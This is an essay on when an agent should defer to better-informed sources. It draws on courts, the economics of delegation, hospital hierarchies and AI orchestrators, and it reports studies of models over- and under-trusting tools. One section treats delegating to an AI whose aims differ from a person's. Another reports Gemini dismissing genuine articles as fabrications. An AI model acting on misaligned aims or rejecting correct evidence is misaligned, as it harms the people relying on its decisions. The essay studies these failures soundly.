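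Ward argues for something close to the second view, at least in court. An expert with strong authority gets the jury to believe a claim as strongly as the expert does. An expert with weak authority supplies evidence, and its weight depends on how good the reasons are for thinking the expert's conclusions are true. Ward objects that Zagzebski overlooks the fact that beliefs, unlike actions, come in degrees. An expert's answer may be more likely to be true than a layperson's guess but still not likely enough to justify a conviction.

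The English case of *R v Dallagher* shows the danger. An expert witness told the jury that he was "absolutely convinced" that the defendant's ear had left a mark on a murder victim's window. The judge said that jurors who were sure he was right could convict on that evidence alone. The Court of Appeal later ordered a retrial, and the prosecution dropped the charges after DNA from the mark turned out not to be Dallagher's. Ward objects that the science of ear prints was too primitive to give the jury any basis for being sure that the expert's confidence was justified.

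Raz's argument works for a follower who cannot tell when the authority is likely to be wrong, but an orchestrator often can. For example, an orchestrator might be 95% confident in its answers on half of all faults and 60% confident on the rest. If it always follows a subagent that is right 80% of the time, it will also be right 80% of the time. If it keeps its own answers where it is 95% confident and follows the subagent on the rest, it will be right 87.5% of the time.

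A clock is the easiest case for the preemption view. A model that has guessed the month from its training cutoff should drop the guess once it reads the clock. The total-evidence view leads to the same conclusion, because a working clock is so reliable that the guess adds almost nothing. The total-evidence view also explains why the model should be suspicious of a clock that shows a date before the model's training cutoff.

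The preemption view is harder to defend in the case of the log. Suppose again that the subagent blames a change for the failed payments, but the orchestrator has a complaint about failed payments from before that change. If the report replaced all of the orchestrator's own reasons, the orchestrator would set aside the one fact that refutes the report. A defender of preemption can answer that the complaint puts the orchestrator in a better position to judge this question, so the subagent is no longer an authority on it. But the orchestrator can find this out only by weighing the complaint against the report, as the total-evidence view recommends.

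Preemption is more plausible when it covers only part of a question. Ward gives the example of a footwear expert who says that a mark at a crime scene strongly supports the claim that the defendant's shoe made it. The jury may accept her word on how strong that support is, but it still has to weigh it against other evidence, such as evidence about whether the defendant was there. Similarly, the orchestrator can replace its guess about what the log contains with the subagent's reading, and work out for itself what that means for the payments.

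Courts also have a reason unrelated to accuracy for keeping the decision. In English law, judges and juries are responsible for reaching a verdict on their own understanding of the evidence, and they may not delegate this to experts. An orchestrator that has to explain a repair to the shop's owner is in a similar position, because the subagent's opinion alone is a poor explanation.

### When the source has other aims

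Giving someone power of attorney is riskier if their aims differ from yours. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, including Levinstein, ask when people should delegate decisions to an AI whose aims may differ from theirs in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2026). The paper starts from total trust.

The first example assumes that the person and the AI share the same aims. The person thinks two possible states of the world are equally likely. The AI gives the first state a probability of 80% when it is true, and the second 90% when it is true. If the person has to bet one point on one of the states, she can expect to break even, while the AI would always pick the winner. Since the AI's probabilities are closer to the truth than hers in both states, she should let it make any decision that depends on which state is true.

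If an AI's aims may differ from a person's, the condition for delegating every decision to it becomes very demanding. For an AI that is certain of its own beliefs and aims, the paper proves that a person should be willing to delegate every decision only if the AI shares every preference she would have after learning what it believes and wants. Otherwise, she might face a choice between two options that they rank differently, and the AI would choose the worse one by her standards. The theorem assumes that the set of possible options is rich enough for such choices to arise.

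Delegating a limited set of decisions does not require this much agreement, because the disagreements may never come up or may do less harm than the AI's advantages do good. One advantage is what the paper calls reach, the range of things an agent can do. In one example, a person can open any of three boxes, and her best choices earn an average of 0.67 points per box. An agent with the same beliefs and aims can also open two other, more valuable boxes, which raises the average to 1.9. Even if the agent charged a one-point fee, which she would rather not pay, she would still gain by delegating.

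In another example, the adviser is better informed, but she should still decide for herself. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 points with equal probability, and leaving it closed gives nothing. Knowing only this, she should open it and can expect 2 points. The adviser has looked into a different box and can therefore rule out one of the three numbers. If he shared her aims, his decisions would earn her an average of 2.33 points. But opening the box is worth either 4 points more to him than to her or 3 points less, with equal probability. He therefore sometimes opens a box she would want closed, or leaves closed a box she would want opened, and her average falls to 1.92, less than the 2 she can expect on her own. The paper uses a different score, which also penalises missed gains, and likewise concludes that she should decide for herself. She would do best if he honestly told her which number to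 rule out and she then made the decision, which would earn her the full 2.33.

Herrmann and colleagues consider a person who delegates to a more capable AI, while the orchestrator would be delegating to a less capable one. Their theorems apply in both directions because they don't depend on which party is more capable. But a weaker source is likely to be more accurate than the orchestrator on only a few questions, so there is even less reason to let it decide everything. It can usually do less, too, though a subagent may have access to a server that the orchestrator cannot change directly.

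Aims can also differ because a subagent typically gets its goal from the orchestrator's instructions, which leave things out. If the orchestrator tells it only to restore payments quickly, the subagent may restart the server during a backup because nobody told it that the backup mattered. The orchestrator can reduce this kind of disagreement by writing better instructions. If the source is the user whom the AI is supposed to serve, the user's aims are the standard. The off-switch game is a model of this situation.

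The paper also assumes that both parties have consistent beliefs and preferences and always maximise expected value. It acknowledges that this rarely holds in practice, particularly for AI systems built on neural networks. A small model that changes its answer when a question is reworded fits this assumption poorly, so its results on past tasks are a better guide than guesses about its preferences.

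### How more information can make delegation worse

Economists have studied delegation for much longer. According to Herrmann and colleagues, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) showed that delegation becomes attractive when the agent is informed and shares the principal's aims, and *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed how the best structure for an organisation depends on the degree of alignment. Both papers assume that the principal knows the agent's bias, which Herrmann and colleagues consider unrealistic for AI.

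*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) makes the same assumption, but its setting is closer to the case of a capable system and a better-informed source. An algorithm makes a prediction, and its designer either acts on it or leaves the decision to a person who has private information and somewhat different aims. Xu's example is the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm gives each report of maltreatment a risk score. The service automatically takes up the reports with the highest scores, and a social worker decides about the others. Xu imagines a worker who knows things about the family that the algorithm does not, but who investigates too rarely because investigations are a lot of work.

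Suppose the designer wants an investigation whenever the probability of maltreatment is above 30%, while the worker investigates only above 60%, so they disagree about every case in between. Xu proves that delegation is strictly better only if the worker's information would always move the probability below both thresholds or above both. The worker will then always do what the designer would have done with the same information.

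A better-informed worker can therefore be worse to delegate to. Suppose a justified investigation gains the designer 7 points and an unnecessary one loses 3, which gives the 30% threshold. The algorithm estimates a 75% risk for each of 100 reports. The table compares three workers, each better informed than the one before.

| Probability of maltreatment, given what the worker knows | Points if the worker decides | Points if the designer always investigates |
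|---|---|---|
| 70% in 50 cases, 80% in 50 | 450 | 450 |
| 45% in 25 cases, 85% in 75 | 412.5 | 450 |
| 15% in 25 cases, 95% in 75 | 487.5 | 450 |

The first worker knows too little to change any decision. The second knows enough to drop 25 cases that the designer would have wanted to investigate. The third also drops 25 cases, but the designer would agree with dropping them.

Extra information can hurt a designer who has to delegate, but never one who is free to act on the prediction alone. Xu shows that if the thresholds differ and the worker's information is imperfect, a rule of always letting the worker decide will sometimes do worse than having no worker. Xu treats the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems as such a rule. That is a strict reading, since a person can oversee a system without making every decision.

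In Xu's model, the worker cannot simply tell the designer what he knows, but an orchestrator can usually ask. If it suspects that a source has different aims, it should ask for the evidence, not just a recommendation, because the source can slant its recommendation. With the second worker's information, the designer would have investigated all 100 cases and got 450 points. With the third worker's information, the designer would have dropped the same 25 cases as that worker and got 487.5 points.

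## What happens in hospitals when a junior sees what a senior has missed?

In a hospital, a student, nurse or trainee often has the decisive fact, while a senior doctor makes the decision. In January 2000, surgeons at a hospital in Llanelli, Wales, operated on a 69-year-old man to remove his right kidney, which had not worked for years. They removed the left one, which was keeping him alive. Peachey (2002), in *'Gross negligence' of surgeons led to kidney blunder*, reported the prosecution's account at the surgeons' trial. One of the surgeons had written "left" in a diary by mistake, and the operating list repeated the error, although the case notes named the correct kidney. A student doctor who was watching said the right kidney should come out, but the surgeon overruled her.

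Two hours after the operation, intensive-care staff noticed the patient was producing no urine. He died five weeks later. According to The Independent's *Surgeons removed wrong kidney in 'catastrophic error'*, a disciplinary hearing later heard that the X-rays had been the wrong way round on the viewing box. The jury acquitted both surgeons of manslaughter on the judge's direction, because a pathologist could not be sure the error had caused the death.

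The student could not have done the operation herself, but she didn't need surgical skill to know which kidney was diseased. The surgeons could have settled the question by reading the notes, and even slight trust in her would have given them reason to. Suppose a surgeon is 99% sure of the side and an observer who names the correct side only 70% of the time objects. By the rule from the server-log example, the surgeon should still be 97.7% sure. The surgeon shouldn't defer to the observer on those odds, but the remaining 2.3% risk of removing a patient's only working kidney is more than enough to justify checking the notes.

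A junior's information can fail to affect a decision because the junior keeps quiet or because the senior does not listen. In Llanelli, the student spoke up but the senior did not listen. *Speaking up* (Srivastava, 2013) describes two physicians who realised after a patient's death that both had doubted his fitness for surgery and neither had said so.

Doctors write about such cases because a patient came to harm and the junior turned out to be right. The cases therefore don't show how often juniors' objections are correct, which a senior would need to know to weigh an objection properly.

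### Why juniors stay silent

The authority gradient is the difference in standing between senior and junior members of a team. Moneypenny (2013), in *Axing the totem pole*, traces the term to aviation and stresses that the gradient depends on perception. A senior may have great formal authority over a junior, but the gradient can still be shallow because of how they treat each other. Seniors are also poor judges of how steep it is. In a 2011 American study that Moneypenny cites, every senior surgeon thought that juniors could question their decisions, but only 55% of the juniors agreed.

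A senior who underestimates the authority gradient will be too reassured by a junior's silence. If a junior notices every mistake, never raises a false alarm and reports 95% of the mistakes, silence is 20 times as probable when there is no mistake as when there is one. If the same junior reports only 55%, silence is only about 2.2 times as probable, so it should reassure the senior much less.

*Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* (Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen, 2014) reviewed 26 mostly American studies of doctors and nurses. It organised the results with a model in which an employee first has to see a risk to the patient, and then considers whether speaking up would achieve anything and whether it would be safe. Staff feared reprisals, conflict and looking incompetent, and some expected that nobody would act on what they said. In one of the studies, nurses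 saw raising a concern as high in risk and low in benefit.

Staff were also less likely to speak when the situation was ambiguous or they felt they knew too little. This is a serious problem when one person has the information and another has the judgement to interpret it. A nurse who notices something odd may not be able to tell whether it matters, when a senior doctor could often tell at once. If the nurse waits until she is sure, the doctor won't hear about it in the cases where the doctor's judgement would help most.

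Formal rank does not always determine who defers. Okuyama and colleagues describe junior doctors who relied on experienced nurses and found it hard to refuse their requests, even when they strongly disagreed.

In *Hierarchy and medical error*, Peadon, Hurley and Hutchinson (2020) reviewed research on doctors who witness an error and concluded that trainees are unhealthily submissive to their seniors. The reasons they identified for trainees staying silent include fears of retribution, of exposure and of undermining the senior doctor. But they also criticised the studies for doing little to analyse what causes the silence, so the research links silence to hierarchy without establishing which of these fears matters most.

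Some staff hesitate to speak up for a more practical reason, which is that they don't know whom to tell. Sur, Besa and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway*, surveyed nursing staff at a large American hospital. Of the 128 whose answers they analysed, 89 had at some point worried that a doctor or other provider might harm a patient. Of those 89, 48 had hesitated because they didn't know whom to contact beyond that person and their own supervisor. About 9% of the staff responded, so the true proportions may differ.

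People's predictions about whether they will speak up are a poor guide to whether they do. Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, gave 1,013 cancer nurses and doctors written descriptions of colleagues' errors. When a supervisor failed to check a prescription, between 74% and 96% said they would speak up, depending on the details. Reports of actual behaviour are less encouraging. LITFL's *Speaking Up*, a guide on a medical education website, cites a 2010 study of 6,500 American nurses and nurse managers in which 84% said that more than a tenth of their colleagues took dangerous shortcuts, but only 17% had shared their concerns with the colleague involved.

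### An order to give blood that the patient had refused

Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, tested what trainees do when a senior's order is plainly wrong. More than forty trainee anaesthetists at two Canadian universities took part in a simulated emergency. The researchers told them the exercise was about teamwork and presented an actor as a new consultant they could expect to work with soon. The patient was a Jehovah's Witness who had explicitly refused blood. The consultant told each trainee to give it anyway, and most did.

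The researchers had also assigned the trainees at random to two kinds of team. In one, the actors followed a strict hierarchy, while in the other they treated each other more as equals. The kind of team made no difference to how strongly the typical trainee objected, but experience did. Final-year trainees challenged the order effectively, while second-year trainees typically asked only one question or stated a concern only once.

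The trainees knew that the patient had refused, and they didn't need better medical judgement than the consultant to know it, but they mostly failed to act on it. A few minutes in a friendly team may do little to change habits that trainees have acquired over years, so the experiment does not show that gradients are harmless.

In interviews afterwards, one trainee described phrasing an objection as a question so that the consultant would not take it as a challenge. Another had hung and connected the bag of blood but did not feel that he had given it, because somebody else had made the decision. The interviewers also suspected that silence persists because consultants are mostly right, so a trainee who says nothing rarely sees a bad result.

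### Why seniors do not listen

At the hospital that Sur and colleagues surveyed, a cardiologist had recently prescribed dofetilide, a heart drug, for a patient whose electrocardiogram showed that the drug would be dangerous. Nurses and pharmacists knew this and objected emphatically. The cardiologist insisted, and the patient developed a life-threatening abnormal heart rhythm.

People also resist advice in laboratory experiments, where much less is at stake. Psychologists typically ask participants for an estimate, show them an adviser's estimate and let them revise their own. They can then calculate how much weight the advice received:

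weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate).

Someone who dates an event to 1800, is told 1900 by an adviser and settles on 1830 has given the advice a weight of 30%. If both people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight is 50%. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinion. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. Advisers also lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

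Power makes this tendency stronger. *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reported a survey of professionals, whose co-workers rated how readily they took advice, and three studies with estimation tasks. People with more power took less advice, partly because they were more confident in their own judgement. In the last study, their final estimates were also less accurate. In the terms of the server-log calculation, power made decision-makers more confident without making them right more often, so they rejected reports they should have accepted.

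Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, found that power also makes people worse at telling good advisers from bad ones. Participants who felt powerful discounted advice from experts and novices alike, while those who felt little power, or a neutral amount, gave experts more weight. The powerful participants felt more confident and more competitive towards their advisers. When the researchers encouraged them to feel cooperative instead, they again gave experts more weight than novices. Estimating quantities in a laboratory is very different from running an operating theatre, but the result suggests that some seniors reject advice because they experience it as a contest. *The ideal-reality gap*, an interview study of nurse managers, similarly warns that managers who mistake a safety concern for a challenge to their authority may discourage nurses from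 raising concerns.

Listening well does not always mean agreeing. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety Listening in High-Risk Situations*, studied transcripts of 45 conversations between pilots, air traffic controllers and others before crashes and near misses. They found 172 occasions when somebody raised a concern, and classified what the listener did next. The table gives five of their categories.

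| Response | What the listener does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing | Acts on the concern | A controller tells a crew to stop because they are taking off from the wrong runway, and they stop. |
| Declining | Refuses because the concern is mistaken or the request is impossible | A captain blames a warning horn on the trim setting, and the first officer correctly replies that the trim is fine. |
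| Questioning | Asks the speaker to repeat or explain | A crew reports a lost engine, and the controller asks how many people are on board and whether the crew can see the airport. |
| Elaborating | Adds information and helps to work out the problem | A first officer smells burning wood, and the crew compare what they have noticed and conclude that the cargo is on fire. |
| Dismissing | Ignores the concern or gives it too little thought | The crew warn a captain that the aircraft is about to stall, and he tells them to back off. |

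Pandolfo and colleagues count the first four responses as engagement. On their view, a senior doctor who hears a wrong diagnosis from a junior listens well by considering it and disagreeing, because accepting it would spread the error. This is a better standard than the usual one in listening research, which treats agreement as a sign of success. But every conversation in their sample came before an accident or a narrow escape, so we cannot tell from the transcripts how often each response prevents harm.

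One near miss in their sample shows how the wording of a request can lose information. In 2017, an Air Canada crew mistook a taxiway for the runway and lined up to land where other aircraft were waiting. They told the controller they saw lights on the runway and asked for confirmation that they could land. The controller confirmed it and added that no other aircraft was on the runway. That was true, but the crew was heading for the taxiway. A pilot waiting there then radioed that the aircraft was coming down on the taxiway, and the controller told the crew to abort the landing.

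The crew mentioned a crucial observation, but they did so while asking a question that the controller could answer without considering it. Permission to land depended on the state of the runway, and the runway was clear. If the crew had asked why they were seeing lights, or the controller had asked where the lights were, one of them would have had to explain the observation.

### How to contradict a senior

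LITFL warns that hinting at a concern and hoping the senior will understand does not work. It recommends the two-challenge rule, which Pian-Smith and colleagues taught to American trainee anaesthetists (*Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule*, 2009). LITFL's example is a senior who plans to give a patient a spinal anaesthetic even though her blood is low in platelets, the cells that help it clot.

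1. The junior states the facts and asks for the senior's view. She says that the platelet count is 80,000, that she has learned not to give a spinal anaesthetic below 100,000, and that she would like the senior to explain.
2. If she gets no sensible answer, she objects again and proposes an alternative. She says that she thinks the plan is unsafe, suggests a general anaesthetic and asks what the senior thinks.
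3. If she still gets no sensible answer, she brings in somebody else to protect the patient and resolve the disagreement.

Each challenge combines a statement with a question, which trainers call advocacy-inquiry. The statement gives the senior the evidence, so the senior can assess the platelet count without first deciding how far to trust the trainee. The question allows for the trainee being wrong. If the senior has a good reason to make an exception, the senior can give it, and the trainee can then withdraw the objection without having accused anyone.

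Graded assertiveness begins gently and becomes more forceful if the senior does not respond. In the version called PACE, the junior probes, alerts, challenges and finally takes emergency action. In the Llanelli operation, a student could have asked whether the surgeon knew that the notes named the right kidney. She could then have said that she thought removing the left one would leave the patient without a working kidney, then warned that it would harm him, and finally told the surgeon to stop. A gentle start lets the senior correct a mistake without losing face, but it takes time, and LITFL notes that there may be no time for niceties in an emergency.

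These methods help a junior to be clear and persistent, but they cannot make the senior change course. The nurses and pharmacists in the dofetilide case had objected forcefully. In its own review, the hospital blamed the lack of a precise way to take the concern further while there was still time. It then listed the names and telephone numbers of people staff could contact, so that a concern no longer depended on one listener. Contacting someone on the list is the third step of the two-challenge rule.

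Another solution is to make the junior's report routine. Bigwood and Frerk, two anaesthetists, discuss the death of Glenda Logsdail, whose breathing tube had gone towards her stomach instead of her lungs. The doctor in charge thought she was having an allergic reaction, and the team treated her for that until it was too late. A monitor would have shown a flat line instead of a trace for each breath. Bigwood and Frerk propose that, every time an anaesthetist inserts a tube, an assistant should say whether they have seen the trace. The assistant needs no courage to do this, because the anaesthetist expects an answer and it contradicts nobody. The assistant also reports an observation instead of endorsing the anaesthetist's conclusion.

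### Whether training helps

Training can change behaviour in a simulator. Okuyama and colleagues report that trainees spoke up more after Pian-Smith's course and after another simulated course. Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, found that trainee anaesthetists taught specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than those given only general teamwork training. Chen, Wu and Kang (2023), in *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up*, combined 11 studies of nurses and found that training improved how they spoke up, but not their attitudes or confidence.

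Other training has been less successful. Jones, Blake and colleagues (2021), in *Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces*, describe a randomised trial in which a 50-minute workshop of presentations and role-play for anaesthetists had no significant effect. In another study, a course improved junior doctors' knowledge of speaking up and their attitudes to it, but not their behaviour. Chen and colleagues found the reverse, so a change in attitudes does not seem to be a reliable sign of a change in behaviour.

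Jones and colleagues reviewed 34 studies, most of which were inconclusive. The great majority measured perceptions, or behaviour in classrooms and simulators, rather than what staff did with real patients. Some reported improvements after training without measuring anything beforehand. *Effectiveness of assertiveness communication training programs for healthcare professionals and students* (2017) reviewed earlier research and found no study that measured the direct effect on clinical outcomes. Peadon and colleagues conclude that simulation training in speaking up does not carry over into practice.

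Training often fails to reduce juniors' reluctance to challenge people above them. After a course in South Korea, medical students felt more confident about raising colleagues' errors, but still had little confidence about raising senior doctors' errors. American nursing students also became more confident about speaking up, but found it as hard as before to speak up to people with more authority.

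Better training for juniors has limited effect if seniors do not listen. Jones and colleagues describe a project that gave the staff of 25 medical practices a forum in which to raise problems safely. It failed in seven practices. In each, a leader, usually the physician or the practice manager, refused to give up control of the agenda or suppressed criticism, and the staff stopped trying. Where physicians encouraged discussion, staff were more likely to report that speaking up had improved.

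Some hospitals have tried to change how seniors listen by sending executives to the wards to ask staff about safety problems. Jones and colleagues report that in one such programme, which researchers followed for six years, incident reports and other methods had missed 73% of the problems that staff raised. The programme resolved 96% of the problems. Elsewhere, executives promised to respond and then did not, which made staff less willing to take part in later efforts.

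The strongest hint of a benefit to patients comes from a programme in ten American hospitals, which Jones and colleagues also describe. It used workshops and shared online resources to improve workplace culture. Six hospitals changed substantially, and their staff said they were no longer afraid to speak up. Death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell more in these six than in the four whose culture did not change. But all ten hospitals received the programme, and they were not assigned to the two groups in advance, so better management could have improved both the culture and the care.

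Studies from 2025 and 2026 do little to clarify what happens. Sur and colleagues surveyed staff about the contact list about a year after the hospital introduced it. Of those surveyed, 79% said they would use it if they thought somebody might harm a patient, but 47% were unsure how, and only 46% felt more confident about reporting concerns. The survey did not measure whether the list had prevented any harm. A 2026 review, *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections*, includes a randomised trial of hygiene training for operating-room staff in Switzerland, 54 of whom trained in simulations and 31 with videos. Neither method significantly improved psychological safety, the sense that colleagues won't embarrass or punish someone for speaking up. The simulation group said they were more willing to speak up, but the experiment with the refused blood shows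 that stated intentions can be a poor guide to behaviour.

Guraya, Ennab and colleagues (2026), in *'If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up'*, note that repeated reviews have found modest, uneven gains from training that are hard to sustain. They interviewed 17 health professionals in Dubai and suggest that trainers have misunderstood the problem. On their account, speaking up is more a judgement about what is appropriate in a particular situation than a skill people have or lack. Their small study cannot test that idea, but the idea fits the finding that the same students become more confident about speaking up to their peers but not to their seniors.

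### Teams with too little hierarchy

This does not mean that hospitals should abolish the gradient. Moneypenny, who directs the Scottish Clinical Simulation Centre, writes that teams that do badly there often lack a leader, because people at a similar level of training do not establish who is in charge, and so nobody makes the decisions. Bigwood and Frerk also warn that a hierarchy can be too shallow. Some of the Canadian trainees agreed that somebody has to be in charge in a crisis, and described consultants who directed the team firmly but changed the plan when a colleague offered a better idea.

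This evidence consists mostly of experienced people's observations, and I know of no trial that has found the best gradient.

But the case for a leader is about who decides, and the surgeon in Llanelli could have read the notes and still made the final decision. Involving more people can also do harm. Okuyama and colleagues cite a small study suggesting that when team members watch for each other's errors, each may take less care because they rely on the others to catch mistakes.

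### Which of these causes could affect AI agents

An orchestrator could discount a report because a small model wrote it, much as powerful people discount advice. Developers can test for this by giving an orchestrator the same report attributed to different models. If its conclusions change even when the report quotes the decisive log entry in full, the orchestrator is probably giving too much weight to rank.

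A badly worded request could also lose a subagent's information, as it nearly did for the Air Canada crew. If the orchestrator in the online shop asks a subagent to confirm that the new payment code is failing, the subagent may find failed payments in the log and truthfully answer yes without mentioning the wrong setting. Asking what changed on the server before the first failure would give the subagent a reason to mention it. A reply form with room only for "yes" or "no" could cause the same problem.

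The dofetilide case also has a close parallel among AI agents. A subagent often reports only to the orchestrator that gave it the task, so if the orchestrator dismisses a warning, it reaches nobody else. Developers could let subagents also send warnings about hard-to-undo actions elsewhere, for example to a human engineer.

Fear for one's career has no clear counterpart in AI agents. A subagent that stops running when its task is done has no promotion to lose. It also has no record of the orchestrator ignoring its last warning, unless somebody puts that in its context. Measures that work by making people feel safer, such as anonymous reporting, therefore have no obvious use for such an agent. Information can still get lost without fear, since human groups often fail to pool what their members know, and AI agents sometimes give up a correct answer when others disagree. The routine check that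 Bigwood and Frerk propose is easier to transfer because it doesn't depend on courage. Before any change that is hard to reverse, an orchestrator can have a second agent report what the log shows, without first telling it the expected answer.

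## Do AI models believe tools and documents that know more than they do?

A search engine, a calculator or a code scanner cannot reason as a language model does, but it may supply a fact that the model lacks. When a tool's result conflicts with what the model learned in training, the model can overtrust the tool, giving up a right answer for a wrong result, or undertrust it, keeping a wrong answer despite a right result.

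### A model that did not accept the date

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. Storyboard18 reported that the model, whose training data ended in 2024, insisted that it was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it articles and images from 2025, it called them fabrications. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes his complaint that the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had no internet connection at first. Once it could look things up, it accepted the date and apologised.

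This was undertrust, though the model had some reason for caution, since anybody can fake an article. Its main mistake was its starting assumption about the date. A model whose data end in 2024 should assume that people are using it in 2025 or later, because developers take time to release a model and people keep using it long afterwards. Even weak evidence should therefore have been enough for it to accept that the year was 2025.

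A model can make the same mistake about a clock. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user's April 2025 post on Google's developer forum, describes how the model noticed dates in 2025 and attributed them to a faulty system clock on the user's machine.

A model can express disbelief in a source in its reasoning and still give a sensible answer. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from February 2026, describes one user's tests of Gemini 3 Pro with a search engine. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model described genuine news from 2026 as "alternate reality or satire" in its reasoning, but then answered sensibly. The user found that it nearly always gave a reasonable answer in the end, after much wasted effort. Some of the agents that Su and colleagues tested did the opposite, noting that an appointment had passed and then telling the user to prepare for it. What a model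 writes about a source is therefore a poor guide to whether it will use the source. One reader of the post suggested teaching models in training that their knowledge will be months out of date when people use them.

### How often memory and tools disagree

*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) tested seven models on questions in mathematics, science and other subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once when told to use only its memory and once when told to use only tools, and a conflict was counted whenever the two answers differed. The conflict rate ranged from 14.1% for GPT-4o to 83.2% for a small Llama model.

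Using a tool did not always give the better answer. With GPT-4o, only the answer from the tool was right on 7.2% of all questions, and only the answer from memory was right on 2.7%. With the small Llama model, the figures were 1.2% and 38.1%. A calculator rarely gets a sum wrong, so many of these errors probably came from models that picked the wrong tool, entered the wrong numbers or misread the result. Cheng and colleagues list such misuse as one cause of conflict, along with out-of-date information and errors in the tools themselves. A model that uses its tools badly may do better relying on memory.

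The paper also reports how often each model wrongly sided with the tool or with its memory. But for six of the seven models, these two percentages add up to exactly the share of questions without a conflict, so they cannot be the error rates that the paper defines. The study shows how common conflicts are, but it does not separate trusting the tool too much from trusting it too little.

### Wrong results that displace right answers

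An older experiment does separate them. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions on topics such as drug doses, Olympic records and the dates of events, first from memory and then with a document that contained the answer. They also made copies of each document with errors that ranged from slight to absurd. The table shows what happened when only the model's memory or only the document was right.

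| Model | Wrong document replaced a right answer (overtrust) | Wrong answer survived a right document (undertrust) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 7% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% |

Only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 gave up right answers over 60% of the time, though the paper's summary says this of models in general. Models adopted a document's answer less often when it was far from the truth or when they were more confident in their own. GPT-4o remembered the maximum daily dose of a sedating drug as 20 mg, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted a document that gave 30 mg and one that gave 45 mg, but kept to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Checking for plausibility catches a misplaced decimal point but misses a 50% error, which could still harm a patient.

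Whether a model should follow a document depends on how often documents are wrong. Most were wrong in this experiment, because Wu and colleagues made up to ten false copies of each. In ordinary use most documents are right, and by the rule from the server-log example, a model that is 80% confident should defer to a document that is right 90% of the time. Their readiness to follow documents also let the models correct 79% to 90% of their own wrong answers.

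A wrong value can do more damage when other agents build on it. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an orchestrator had the correct value of an identifier in memory, but a search subagent returned an incorrect one. A coding subagent used the incorrect value in a calculation, and the final answer was wrong. In other cases, a search found nothing and the model reported that it had insufficient information, although it might have remembered the answer without tools. An empty search is weak evidence against a remembered fact, especially an obscure one. The orchestrator and subagents were all the small model Qwen3-8B, and the paper offers these cases as illustrations without counting how often they occur. But access to tools lowered the model's score on a test of graduate-level science from 44.9% to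 39.9%, which Żywot and colleagues attribute to indiscriminate searches that overrode correct memories.

### Worse than having no tool

An unreliable tool can do more harm than having no tool. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept agents' instructions and available actions the same, and varied only whether tool calls returned correct results, misleading results or no information. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages, the misleading search results were passages about other topics. On arithmetic problems, a faulty calculator's answers were off by about 10%, and it gave the same wrong answer each time the agent repeated a calculation.

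| Task and model | Correct results | No information | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact-checking, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The HotpotQA scores measure, from 0 to 100, how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

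Zhang and colleagues interpret these results as overtrust. The calculator result supports this interpretation best, because the model could solve about half the problems without help but solved far fewer with a calculator that was slightly wrong. The search results are harder to interpret. With misleading pages, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps, so it may have kept searching unsuccessfully for a better page instead of believing the pages it had, though in either case it failed to use what it already knew.

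A single bad result did much less harm than a series of them. When only the first search misled Qwen2.5-7B and later ones worked normally, it scored 39.1, well above its 22.3 with no information. An orchestrator that receives a doubtful report from one subagent may therefore recover if it can get good evidence later, but not if all its information comes through the same faulty channel.

The experiment is less informative about undertrust, because the scores do not measure how often the models ignored a correct page. The models clearly used correct results, since they scored much higher with them.

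### Alarms that models check and assurances they accept

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether models trust reassuring claims about code more or less than alarming ones. The models had to decide whether a piece of C or C++ code contained a security flaw, and they were given notes from a scanner, a program that examines code without running it. Liu and Gao used pairs of functions from before and after a real security fix, and falsified some of the notes. Some false notes claimed that flawed code contained a safety check it lacked (a false assurance), and others claimed that repaired code lacked a check it had (a false alarm). The study covered eleven model configurations from four companies and 16,572 audits.

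False assurances misled many of the models. Compared with true notes about the same operations, they cut the share of flaws that deepseek-chat found from 75% to 64% and lowered detection by 19 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. With them, deepseek-chat correctly judged more of the repaired functions safe (79%, up from 67%), because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

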